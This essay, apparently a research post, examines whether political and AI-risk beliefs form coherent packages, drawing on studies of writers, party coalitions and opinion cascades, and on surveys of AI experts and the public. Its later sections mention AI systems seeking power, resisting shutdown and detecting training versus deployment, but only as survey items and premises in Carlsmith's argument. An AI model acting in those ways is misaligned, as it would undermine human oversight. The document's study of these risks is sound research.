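The writers were ahead of Congress by roughly a decade or more in dropping the old combination and by about 20 years in adopting the new one. Noel found that writers also moved before Congress in the realignments over slavery and abortion.

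The writers and the parties could still have come to agree because writers adopted their party's positions. To check this, Noel placed the writers on a map of votes in the House of Representatives, where members who often vote together appear close to each other. A writer who favored labor unions, for example, counted as voting for regulations that protected them. On the map for 1949–50, the line from liberal to conservative writers crossed the line from Democrats to Republicans at nearly a right angle. By 1989–90 the two lines were close together. When Noel put the writers of 1970 and 1990 on the 1949–50 map, they fit it much as the writers of 1950 had, so the lines had converged because the parties moved.

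This is good evidence about the order of events, though it depends on judgments about which votes match which opinions, and on the assumption that a labor bill in the 1990s raised the same question as one in the 1950s. Even a perfectly measured lead would not prove that writers caused the change. If writers and parties were responding to the same events, the writers would still move first, because a columnist can take up civil rights overnight while a party has to persuade or replace hundreds of legislators. The samples also include politicians who wrote, such as Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson, so the two groups were not entirely separate.

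### Bargains between groups

Packages have also formed in Congress without much help from writers. Party-line voting was near a peak around 1900, when writers' opinions were still poorly organized. Noel attributes much of this to strong leaders such as Thomas Reed, who became Speaker of the House in 1889. Reed's Republicans wanted a tariff, but some of them also wanted the government to mint silver, which the leadership opposed. The leaders agreed that the government would buy silver instead, and the compromise passed both chambers on a party-line vote. Someone who saw only the votes might mistake this bargain for a philosophy that requires both tariffs and silver purchases.

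*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues 2012), which Noel co-wrote, describes a simple model of why legislators make such bargains, taken from earlier work by Thomas Schwartz and John Aldrich. Each of three legislators has a bill that is worth 3 to their own district and costs each of the other two districts 1. If each legislator votes only for their own bill, every bill fails and every district gets 0. If all three bills pass, each district gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But two legislators can do better by backing each other's bills and rejecting the third, which gives each of their districts 3 − 1 = 2 and leaves the third district with a loss of 2. In a legislature full of such alliances, support for one bill will predict support for another even if the bills have nothing in common.

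Bawn and colleagues think that interest groups and activists make most of these bargains, outside the legislature. They imagine a country where shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want new schools, coffee growers want a highway and the clergy want to ban alcohol. The groups trim their demands and back one candidate. Later the coalition splits. The teachers and coffee growers join saloon keepers in a Freedom Party, which leaves the shepherds and clergy in a Heritage Party. After many elections, people see the two programs as rival worldviews. The Heritage program looks like a defense of a religious herding society's traditions, and voters who own no sheep support it because they value social order.

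Real parties have made comparable bargains. In 1947 the Republican Speaker, Joe Martin, said that his party would not create a commission against discrimination in hiring because industrialists who funded the party would stop contributing. Among Democrats in Congress in the 1940s, the strongest supporters of civil rights came from districts with many union members rather than many Black residents. By the time Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater took opposite sides on civil rights in 1964, unions and activists had been pressing for a new alignment for at least 20 years.

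Karol (2009) also treats parties as coalitions of groups, but gives politicians a larger part in managing them. A party may change its position because a group in its coalition wants something new, because the party is bringing in a new group, or because no organized group cares about the issue and party leaders are free to experiment. Karol finds that sitting politicians changed positions far more often than earlier researchers had recognized. Bawn and colleagues put more weight on nominations. In the early 1990s, for instance, opponents of abortion won seats in Congress after activists defeated economically conservative Republicans in primaries.

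The two accounts are partly compatible. Bawn and colleagues accept that left-wing writers had become more sympathetic to Black Americans by 1930, and say that unions and liberal activists began pressing the Democrats at about the same time. Writers could have supplied the argument that labor and civil rights belonged together, and the unions could have supplied the money and votes. The unions might have joined the cause even without that argument, because they had their own reasons to want Black workers as members.

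Ordinary voters may have limited which positions writers and groups could combine. O'Brian (2020), in *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, argues that the parties divided easily over abortion and gun control in the 1980s and 1990s because their voters had already divided over civil rights in the 1960s. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of a later book by O'Brian, Americans' racial attitudes were correlated with their views on other cultural issues well before the parties emphasized those issues. If so, a party that attracted supporters of civil rights would also have gained many voters who already leaned toward the position it later took on abortion. This would explain the links among cultural issues better than it explains their links to views on taxes.

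### Replaying the same issues

We cannot observe directly whether the parties could have ended up with each other's positions, because history happened only once. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tried to find out by letting opinions on the same issues spread through several separate groups of people. In an opinion cascade, people follow those who chose before them, so a few early choices can influence everyone who comes later.

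The researchers recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to ten "worlds". Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 statements, chosen because people had few settled or partisan views about them. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, shown in blue for Democrats and red for Republicans. Each answer updated what the next person in that world saw. In the other two worlds, people answered without this information.

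The first experiment had 2,271 participants. In the two worlds without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. With influence, the average gap between the parties grew from about 10 to 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party, and from 8 to 21 points among the rest.

But the party that favored a statement often differed from one world to another. Macy and colleagues compared the eight influenced worlds in pairs, which gave 28 comparisons for each statement. In 49 percent of all comparisons, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in the other, about the rate expected by chance. They also report that the parties swapped sides on 13 of the 20 statements. That figure must include only the clearest reversals. A statement can change sides in at most 16 of its 28 comparisons, so 13 statements could account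 for reversals in no more than 37 percent of all comparisons.

Some of the 49 percent is noise. If the parties barely differ on a statement in some world, chance determines which one agrees with it more. But noise can't explain the whole result, since reversals were much less common when the researchers randomly divided the uninfluenced participants into two groups of similar size.

The connections between issues were just as unstable. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years, with a correlation of −.23. In another, the correlation was .20. On average, the correlations between statements in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in the same correlations in another. A researcher who surveyed any single world would have found packages, and could probably have thought of a philosophy to explain each one.

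The first ten people to answer had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among them correlated at .67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence correlated less strongly with that later gap, though the paper gives this correlation as .18 in one place and .43 in another.

Of the statements the article names, the one about robot lawyers is the closest to AI. In one world, most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans disagreed. None of the named statements is about the danger of advanced AI.

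The design made early accidents more likely to last by showing participants which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of 50. If participants had seen the margins, small early leads might have had less influence and later participants might have corrected them. Macy and colleagues reply that people outside experiments also tend to know which party supports a policy without knowing how popular it is with each side. They found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike, though they could not rule out that this would happen eventually.

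A more important limitation is that Macy and colleagues deliberately chose statements on issues where people did not already have strong views. They accept that religious and ideological commitments influence opinions on subjects such as abortion. Their experiment is strong evidence that an arbitrary package can form and look meaningful, but it does not show how many of today's packages formed that way.

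A second experiment gave the same statements to 2,310 people, but participants first chose an explanation for their party's likely position and predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. The parties still swapped sides between worlds, but their positions were more predictable. The gap between the parties in the worlds without influence now correlated at .69 with the gap in the influenced worlds, compared with .42 for the first ten people's answers. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew attention away from what others had said and toward how each statement might appeal to the party.

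### Is there an essence behind left and right?

In *The Myth of Left and Right*, Hyrum and Verlan Lewis (2022) argue that the American packages have no common core. The myth, they write, is "the false belief that there is an essence behind the political spectrum." They contrast an essentialist theory, in which one underlying principle or disposition produces all of a side's positions, with a social theory, in which left and right are groups whose members adopt whatever positions the group currently holds.

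Changes in the packages are the natural evidence for the social theory. A review of the book for Religion & Liberty Online describes a television series in which a liberal and a conservative commentator often recorded their remarks separately. When the subject was abortion, each assumed the other would oppose it, and both defended it. George H. W. Bush emphasized his support for family planning when he ran for Congress as a Republican in Texas in 1966. Both Bush and the conservative commentator would have had a harder time in the Republican Party a generation later.

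Americans' positions now come in two packages, but this does not show which theory is right. As the Washington Examiner's *Busting the myth of Left and Right* points out, people would also sort themselves into two parties if there really were two philosophies.

One of the best replies is that some combinations keep recurring. Christopher Cochrane studied surveys and party platforms from 21 Western countries since 1945 and concluded, according to a University of Toronto summary, that left and right describe a meaningful and measurable pattern of disagreement. If the packages were purely accidental, they should differ from country to country, as they did across Macy's worlds. But Western countries, unlike those worlds, have influenced one another. The terms "left" and "right" spread from the French Revolution, and parties read one another's programs. Shared interests could also produce recurring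 combinations. Factory workers in Sweden and Canada might both favor unions and public pensions without sharing a philosophy or copying anyone.

The 99-nation study also found that cultural and economic conservatism usually do not go together, although attitudes to abortion and homosexuality do. The case for an essence is therefore much stronger within a single set of issues than across the whole left-right package.

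Caplan makes a different objection in *Semi-Intellectual*, an exchange with the Lewises. He argues that if ideologies changed by 1 percent a century, that would be strong evidence for an essence, while a change of 1 percent a day would be strong evidence against one. The true rate is somewhere in between, so he sees no reason to adopt the extreme position. Noel's findings support him. The writers' package of 1950 was still largely intact in 1990, which suggests it was more than a fashion, but the same study shows race and economics moving from one combination to the opposite one.

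In an interview hosted by the University of Texas, Caplan called the social theory 85 percent true, while the Lewises insisted it was 100 percent true. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because Verlan Lewis has since clarified that people can think coherently across many issues, as some do through Christianity or the philosophy of Aristotle. He argues that left and right are not philosophies of this kind.

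People can also later find good reasons for a package that began as a bargain. Suppose unions backed civil rights only because they needed Black members. A voter today could still conclude on her own, from a belief in equality, that the law should protect both unions and minorities. That belief would explain why she wants both policies, even if the bargain explains why one party offers them together. But economic conservatives in Congress were once more sympathetic to Black Americans than economic liberals were, and a voter of that period could have connected civil rights with free markets by arguing that the law should let everyone work and trade on equal terms.

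## Do beliefs about AI risk come in packages?

American parties and pressure groups have had more than a century to assemble packages of political beliefs, and researchers have decades of interviews in which to look for them. For beliefs about AI, there are only a few recent surveys, most of them designed to study something else. Field's survey addresses the question most directly.

### Nine statements

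Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety, along with counterarguments, from transcripts of 42 interviews Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers about the standard arguments for existential risk. Field turned the nine most common into survey statements and emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10 percent responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did this research.

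Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists shortened versions of the statements, the share of all participants who agreed with each, and the average rating in each of three groups.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
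| 3. Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
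| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there are very few of them. Field lists ten, yet all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, rounded (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.29 is 30/7), which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. By the same reasoning, the industry averages come from 14. The percentages in Field's chart of when people want AGI built all fit a total of 86 respondents, not 111, and Field says that only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, but they are consistent with one another.

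### Tools and agents

Field concluded that experts divide into two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

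The evidence for this is a network diagram. Field calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of ten items (the nine statements and the question of when to build AGI) and drew a line between two items if their correlation was statistically significant and at least .25 in either direction. With about 80 respondents, if none of the answers were related, chance would produce roughly one line among the 45 pairs.

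The appendix charts the correlations for two of the statements. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated with every other statement except the one about AI welfare, at between .22 and .33 in absolute value. Seven of eight correlations being this large is very unlikely to be chance, so at least some beliefs about AI risk go together among experts. Concern for AI welfare was hardly related to anything else in the survey. Knowing that a researcher fears catastrophe therefore helps slightly in guessing their view of off switches, but not their view of whether AIs could have interests.

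These are weak correlations. Even at .33, one answer accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in the other. With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .12 to .51. Converse found an average correlation of .23 between domestic issues among voters and .53 among candidates for Congress, though he used a different coefficient. Measurement error presumably lowers the expert correlations too, since each belief was measured with only one question. If each question had a reliability of .6, correcting for this error would raise a correlation of .33 to .55.

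The safety researchers may account for part of the pattern. Seven people whose averages are this far from everyone else's would by themselves produce a correlation of about .13 between "overstated" and "turn off", even if the two opinions were unrelated among safety researchers and among everyone else. That is about half the correlation needed for a line in the diagram. Field recruited most of these people through a safety fellowship, so their share of the sample is not evidence of their share of the field.

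The diagram also groups statements rather than people. Height and weight are correlated without people falling into two distinct groups, and a correlation of .3 between two opinions is compatible with most experts being somewhere in the middle. At least 20 percent of participants must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, because 43 percent agreed with the first statement and 77 percent with the second. Holding both opinions is reasonable, but it combines statements from Field's two worldviews.

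"Tool" and "agent" may not be the best names for the division either. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated and by 1.6 on whether people can turn AIs off. They differed by only 0.5 on whether AIs will be tools without goals and by 0.4 on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. So the groups disagreed more about how dangerous AI is than about what kind of thing it is. One of the groups had only seven people, so this is only weak evidence.

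Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random and then presented the statements again. The texts ranged from a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner to a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Answers moved slightly toward concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and Field takes this resistance as further evidence that the worldviews are robust. This evidence is weak because, with only about 22 readers per text, the survey could easily have missed an effect as large as those of Coppock and Green's op-eds.

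### Who had heard of instrumental convergence?

Field's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The 21 percent are only those who said they knew the idea well or a fair amount. Participants could also answer that they knew a little about it, had heard of it, or had never heard of it. Another table shows that 63 percent chose one of the last two answers, so at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably many more.

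The middle column below is what remains after subtracting the two published figures from 100.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

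People who knew these concepts better were less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the first group probably had only about 20 people, so 15 percent would be three, and it presumably included most of the safety researchers.

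Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people may also read the research because they already find the risk worrying. Either way, knowing the vocabulary of AI safety seems to be part of the package.

### What researchers bring up themselves

A participant who rates nine statements about AI risk has to think about AI risk, even if they would not have brought it up themselves. Converse's open questions avoided this problem by letting people raise their own ideas. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) included a similarly open question in a survey of AI researchers: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In mid-2024, their team at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had recently published papers on AI, about 4 percent of those they invited.

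O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and that extreme scenarios take up too much of the public debate.

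The 3 percent figure for existential risk is low partly because of how finely they divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Twelve percent is still a small minority, and four categories of misuse and overuse make up nearly 25 percent.

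This 3 percent isn't comparable to the 77 percent in Field's survey who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The 3 percent comes from an open question, which measures what comes to mind first, whereas Field's respondents rated their agreement with a statement they were given. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of human extinction might still name misinformation in answer to an open question, because it is already happening.

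Converse's interviews could provide more evidence about packages than this question can, because he classified how people reasoned, while O'Donovan and colleagues classified only the subject of one worry per person. Someone who writes "misinformation" may have a theory of how AI will affect society, or may just be recalling a recent news article.

But the researchers also answered other questions, and some of these answers went together. About half (51 percent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent volunteered a worry about existential risk or alignment and 2 percent a worry about hype, compared with 1 percent and 10 percent among those who did not. This resembles a division into two camps, although the great majority of both groups named something else.

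Believers in inevitability were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to think the risks were overstated. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, respondents who believed AGI is coming were more likely to favor speed and also more likely to fear catastrophe, though presumably these were different people. Experts who agree about whether AGI will arrive may therefore hold opposing views about what to do, which a single scale from skeptical to concerned would not capture.

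### Four dangers on one scale

Members of the public have had less reason to think about these questions, so Converse would expect their opinions to be poorly connected. One recent survey seems to show the opposite. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a study of how people react when political campaigns use chatbots, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons how far they agreed that AI poses four dangers, concerning jobs, loss of control, war and human extinction. They averaged the four answers into a single score.

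The score had a reliability of .82 in the United States and .81 in Britain. This kind of reliability, called Cronbach's alpha, measures how consistently several questions rank the same people. It rises with the number of questions (k) and with the average correlation between them (r). If answers to each question vary by about the same amount,

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and solving for the average correlation gives

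r = α ÷ (k − (k − 1) × α)

This is .82 ÷ (4 − 3 × .82), or about .53, for the American sample and about .52 for the British sample.

At first glance, ordinary Americans' opinions about AI dangers are as tightly connected as the domestic policy opinions of Converse's candidates for Congress. This is true even though the dangers are very different. Losing one's job to a chatbot and dying in a robot uprising have little in common except that both involve AI.

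The most likely explanation is that the questions mostly measured a general worry about AI. By the product rule, a single attitude that correlates at .73 with each answer is enough to produce correlations of .53 between the answers, even if nobody has connected one danger to another. Someone who dislikes AI can agree that it will take jobs, start wars and kill everyone without having thought about how it would do any of these things. As with Feldman's questions about equality, a habit of agreeing with survey statements could raise the correlations further, because agreeing was always the worried answer.

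The score does predict how people react to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to imagine hearing from a campaign they disagreed with, through either a human or a chatbot. People objected more to the chatbot, and the gap was larger among those with high scores. In both countries, each additional point on the seven-point risk scale added 0.20 points to the chatbot's effect on how much people wanted to avoid such campaigns in future. A campaign chatbot poses no threat of extermination, so this result fits a general aversion to AI better than a considered theory of its dangers.

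Someone with a reasoned worldview would often give different answers to the four questions. One of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worried about how criminals, armies and greedy companies would use much stupider AI, and not at all about a rogue superintelligence. That person might agree strongly about war and disagree strongly about extinction. If many people thought this way, the average correlation would be lower than .53, even though their opinions would be better thought out.

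### Kinds of worry or amounts of worry?

Averages and correlations can hide groups of people who combine their opinions in different ways. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such groups among 5,255 Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Six questions covered concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connections and lost jobs. Three more covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation went far enough.

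People's answers about the six worries were moderately associated with one another, with Cramér's V (which runs from 0 to 1) between .33 and .45. Their opinions about regulation were only weakly associated with the worries, at .09 to .17. So knowing that someone was very worried about AI did little to help predict whether they thought the government should do more about it.

Rafe and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which tries to sort people into groups so that, within each group, knowing one answer no longer helps predict another. They settled on four:

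| Group | Share | Typical answers to the six worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, with about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that Americans mostly range from low to high concern, although the researchers say that these groups differ qualitatively and not just in their level of concern. Members of three of the four groups typically gave the same answer to all six questions, and the groups differ mainly in which answer they gave. Nobody appears to have found a large group that worries about jobs but not about misinformation, for example. The four groups also do not explain all the associations, since 26 of the 36 pairs of answers were still related within them.

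The pattern continued in the survey's questions about driving. People in the Extreme Alarm group were the most likely to see speeding, drunk driving and drivers on cellphones as serious local problems. Rafe and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a worldview that covers many kinds of risk. It may instead mean that some people worry more than others, or just that some prefer the strongest answer available.

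General worry about AI did not fully predict answers to a concrete question about what AI can do. When Pew asked whether AI or humans would drive better, the Moderate Skeptics favored humans more than any other group, including the Extreme Alarm group. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust, but 79 percent of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 46 percent of the Moderate Skeptics. Perhaps people in the Extreme Alarm group are prone to alarm in general, including about human drivers.

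None of the Pew questions concerned extinction or loss of control, so they can't be used to tell whether people form camps over those risks. A German survey comes closer. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzes June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people, about 40 percent of whom strongly agreed that AI will become uncontrollable.

They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the first helps predict the second, once the other answers with arrows to it are taken into account. A computer searched for the set of arrows that best fit the data, within some rules, such as that opinions about AI could not influence a person's age. The arrows do not establish causes, but the network can estimate how likely one answer is given another:

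| If a person thinks that ... | Chance of strongly fearing uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|
| AI will make life easier (strongly agree) | 23% |
| AI will make life easier (strongly disagree) | 64% |
| AI will spread more false information (strongly agree) | 56% |
| AI will spread more false information (strongly disagree) | 19% |
| EU regulation of AI is appropriate | 29% |
| EU regulation of AI is not strict enough | 60% |

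Germans who expected AI to be useful were much less afraid of it. This again looks like a general attitude for or against AI, because whether AI makes life easier has little to do with whether people can control it. If anything, a very useful machine might be harder to control, because nobody would want to switch it off. Cremaschi and colleagues report that expected usefulness explains 41 percent of the variation in fear, which seems too high. With the four answers scored from 1 to 4, the probabilities they report imply about 12 percent, or a correlation of roughly .35.

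Voting intention barely predicted the fear. Similarly, in the American data, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the Extreme Alarm group, but party, age, income and the other background characteristics together were poor predictors of which of Rafe and colleagues' groups people belonged to. Whatever links the public's worries about AI, it was not yet part of the left-right package in either country when these surveys took place.

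Cremaschi and colleagues also built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, using the reasons they gave in their own words. Among those who saw a risk, jobs, loss of control, misuse, data and effects on society were all closely linked. These links don't necessarily mean that the concerns come as a package, because an arrow can also stand for a negative relationship. If most people interviewed by telephone gave only one or two reasons, those who mentioned jobs would be less likely to mention anything else.

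### Are experts more constrained than the public?

Converse's theory predicts that experts' beliefs about AI will be more closely connected than the public's. The available figures appear to contradict it.

| Who answered | Which answers | Strength of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Field) | "AGI is too far away" and seven other statements | .22 to .33 |
| American public (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch) | Four dangers of AI | about .53 on average |
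| American public (Rafe and colleagues) | Six worries about AI | .33 to .45 |
| German public (Cremaschi and colleagues) | AI's usefulness and fear of losing control of it | about .35 |

The figures are not comparable, because the surveys used different measures and asked different kinds of questions. Field asked about timelines, off switches and whether safety work wastes time, and agreement was sometimes the worried answer and sometimes the relaxed one. Two of the three public surveys mostly asked people how bad various things would be. Experts' answers to the same four questions about danger might well correlate above .53, and the public's answers to Field's nine statements might hardly correlate at all.

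A fair comparison needs both groups to answer the same questions, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe two surveys that come close. In one, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 percent, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. The public was more often "ambiguous" (45.9 percent, against 28.8 percent of scientists) or skeptical (25.3 against 9.5), and less often positive (4.4 against 20.6).

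If constraint means being consistently for or against AI, the scientists were no more constrained than anyone else. About 30 percent of each group was either positive or skeptical, though the groups differed in which side these people took and in what everyone else thought. But a person can consistently think that AI could both cure diseases and help terrorists, because powerful technologies are often both useful and dangerous. Researchers who treat "for" and "against" as the only coherent positions will count this person as confused.

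The other survey, by Pew, compared 1,013 AI experts with the public and found that experts were more optimistic but that both groups wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their respondents with British surveys and found that 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public. Both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. These comparisons show what each group thinks on average. Comparing constraint would require calculating the correlations between answers separately for experts and the public, which Pew's data may allow for worries about everyday harms.

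The best clue so far is which beliefs correlate. Members of the public who fear one danger from AI tend to fear the others, and they differ mainly in how much. Researchers seem more inclined to separate the dangers, with some worried about superintelligence and others about the people who predict it. Converse found the reverse in politics, where politicians' positions on different issues were more closely linked than those of most voters.

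## How much of the AI pattern could logic explain?

Logic does little to explain why Americans' views on abortion predict their views on taxes, because neither view bears on the other. It could explain more about views on AI, because many of the questions are steps in a single argument. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can't consistently expect it to kill everyone, and someone who expects that it will must think people will fail to stop it. Joshi's case against partisans assumes that the issues are independent, so it is harder to apply to people who hold a complete set of views about AI.

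### One argument in several steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith presents the argument as a series of premises and assigns a probability to each. The premises are roughly that people will become able to build AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; that some of these systems will seek power to achieve goals nobody intended; that they will gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently; and that this will be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into more claims, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

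A simplified version has three steps: people build such AI by 2100 (A), it seeks power (B), and nobody stops it (C). The chance of catastrophe by this route is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third probabilities are conditional, which means that they assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose Nadia and Tom both put the chance of A at 80 percent but disagree about the rest:

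Nadia: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent

Tom: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

Both are reasoning correctly. Logic ties each person's estimate to that person's premises, but it doesn't say which premises are right.

Logic does determine how their estimates must change if one of them changes a premise. If Tom accepts Nadia's 50 percent for the second step, his estimate must rise tenfold, to 1.2 percent, which closes only about 5 percent of the gap between them in percentage points. If Nadia accepts Tom's 5 percent instead, her estimate falls to 2 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. So the same crux can look trivial or decisive, depending on who changes the premise and whether the gap is measured in percentage points or ratios.

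### What the steps predict about a survey

Now suppose a researcher surveys thousands of people who all reason like this, and whose views on the three steps are unrelated. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(risk) = log P(A) + log P(B given A) + log P(C given A and B)

On a log scale, the difference between 1 and 10 percent counts as much as the difference between 10 and 100 percent. Suppose people's answers vary equally on each step, with variance v. Because the steps are independent, the variance of the sum is 3v, and the covariance of each step with the sum is v. The correlation between any one step and the overall estimate is therefore

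v ÷ √(v × 3v) = 1 ÷ √3 ≈ .58

The correlation between any two steps is zero. With six independent steps instead of three, each would correlate with the overall estimate at 1 ÷ √6, or about .41.

Logic can explain why people who expect AI to seek power also think catastrophe is more likely, but not why they should also expect AI to arrive soon or to be hard to stop. Yet in Field's survey, the view that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at .22 or more with opinions about later steps, such as whether AIs will have goals and whether people can turn them off.

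Recruitment can produce some of this correlation. Suppose the answers to the three steps are normally distributed and unrelated in the population. If a researcher recruits only the most worried tenth and the least worried tenth, the steps will correlate at about .43 in the sample. People rarely reach an extreme estimate through one step alone, so the most worried tend to be high on all three and the least worried low on all three. Field's sample was not this extreme, but it did include safety researchers from a fellowship program.

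Within a camp, the effect reverses. Among people with exactly the same overall estimate, estimates for any two of the three steps would correlate at −.5, because someone who is more worried about one step must be less worried about another to reach the same total. A positive correlation among people who agree about the overall risk would therefore be good evidence that something besides the argument connects their views.

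Whatever connects these beliefs could still be reasonable. One possibility is shared evidence. For example, a person impressed by a new chatbot might expect AGI sooner and also doubt that anyone understands such systems well enough to control them. Another is a shared concept, such as agency. Someone who pictures advanced AI as an agent with plans of its own will tend to expect it to have goals, resist being switched off and compete with people for resources. A third is something other than logic, such as temperament or the views of one's friends.

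### Which beliefs bear on which?

How much logic leaves unexplained depends on the pair of beliefs. In some pairs, one belief entails the other, so accepting the first and rejecting the second is a contradiction. In other pairs, one belief is evidence for the other but does not prove it.

| Pair of beliefs | Connection | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100; AI able to cause it will exist by 2100 | Entailed | The first can't be true without the second |
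| Nobody will build AGI this century; AGI will cause no catastrophe this century | Entailed | AGI can't do harm before it exists |
| Existing methods can produce AGI; AGI is near | Evidential | Fewer discoveries remain to be made |
| AIs will be tools without goals; people can switch them off | Evidential | A system without goals has no reason to resist |
| AGI is near; AI will be hard to control | Evidential but weak | Researchers have less time to learn how |
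| AI will make the economy grow extremely fast; AI will cause a catastrophe | Evidential, in a disputed direction | Growth could show that AI is powerful or that it is under control |
| Some AIs have welfare; people will lose control of AI | None | A being that can suffer may be powerless |
| AI will divide Democrats from Republicans; AI will cause a catastrophe | Little or none | Parties can disagree about safe and dangerous technologies |

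The belief that AI is only a tool and the belief that people can switch it off are less closely linked than they may seem. People could be unable to switch off a program that runs a power grid, even if it has no goals, because hospitals depend on it. An AI with elaborate plans of its own could be easy to switch off if it runs on one closely watched computer. The two beliefs support each other mainly for people who think they would lose control because AI resisted them.

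Short timelines and difficulty of control are even less closely tied. If AGI arrives in five years, researchers will have less time to prepare, which is a good reason to worry. But controlling it might be just as hard in a hundred years. An early AGI would also probably be developed from today's language models, which could reassure a person who thinks that training on human writing gives AI human values. A person can therefore hold either view of control and expect AGI soon without contradiction. If nearly everyone who expects AGI soon also expects it to be uncontrollable, the logical connection between the two beliefs doesn't explain their agreement.

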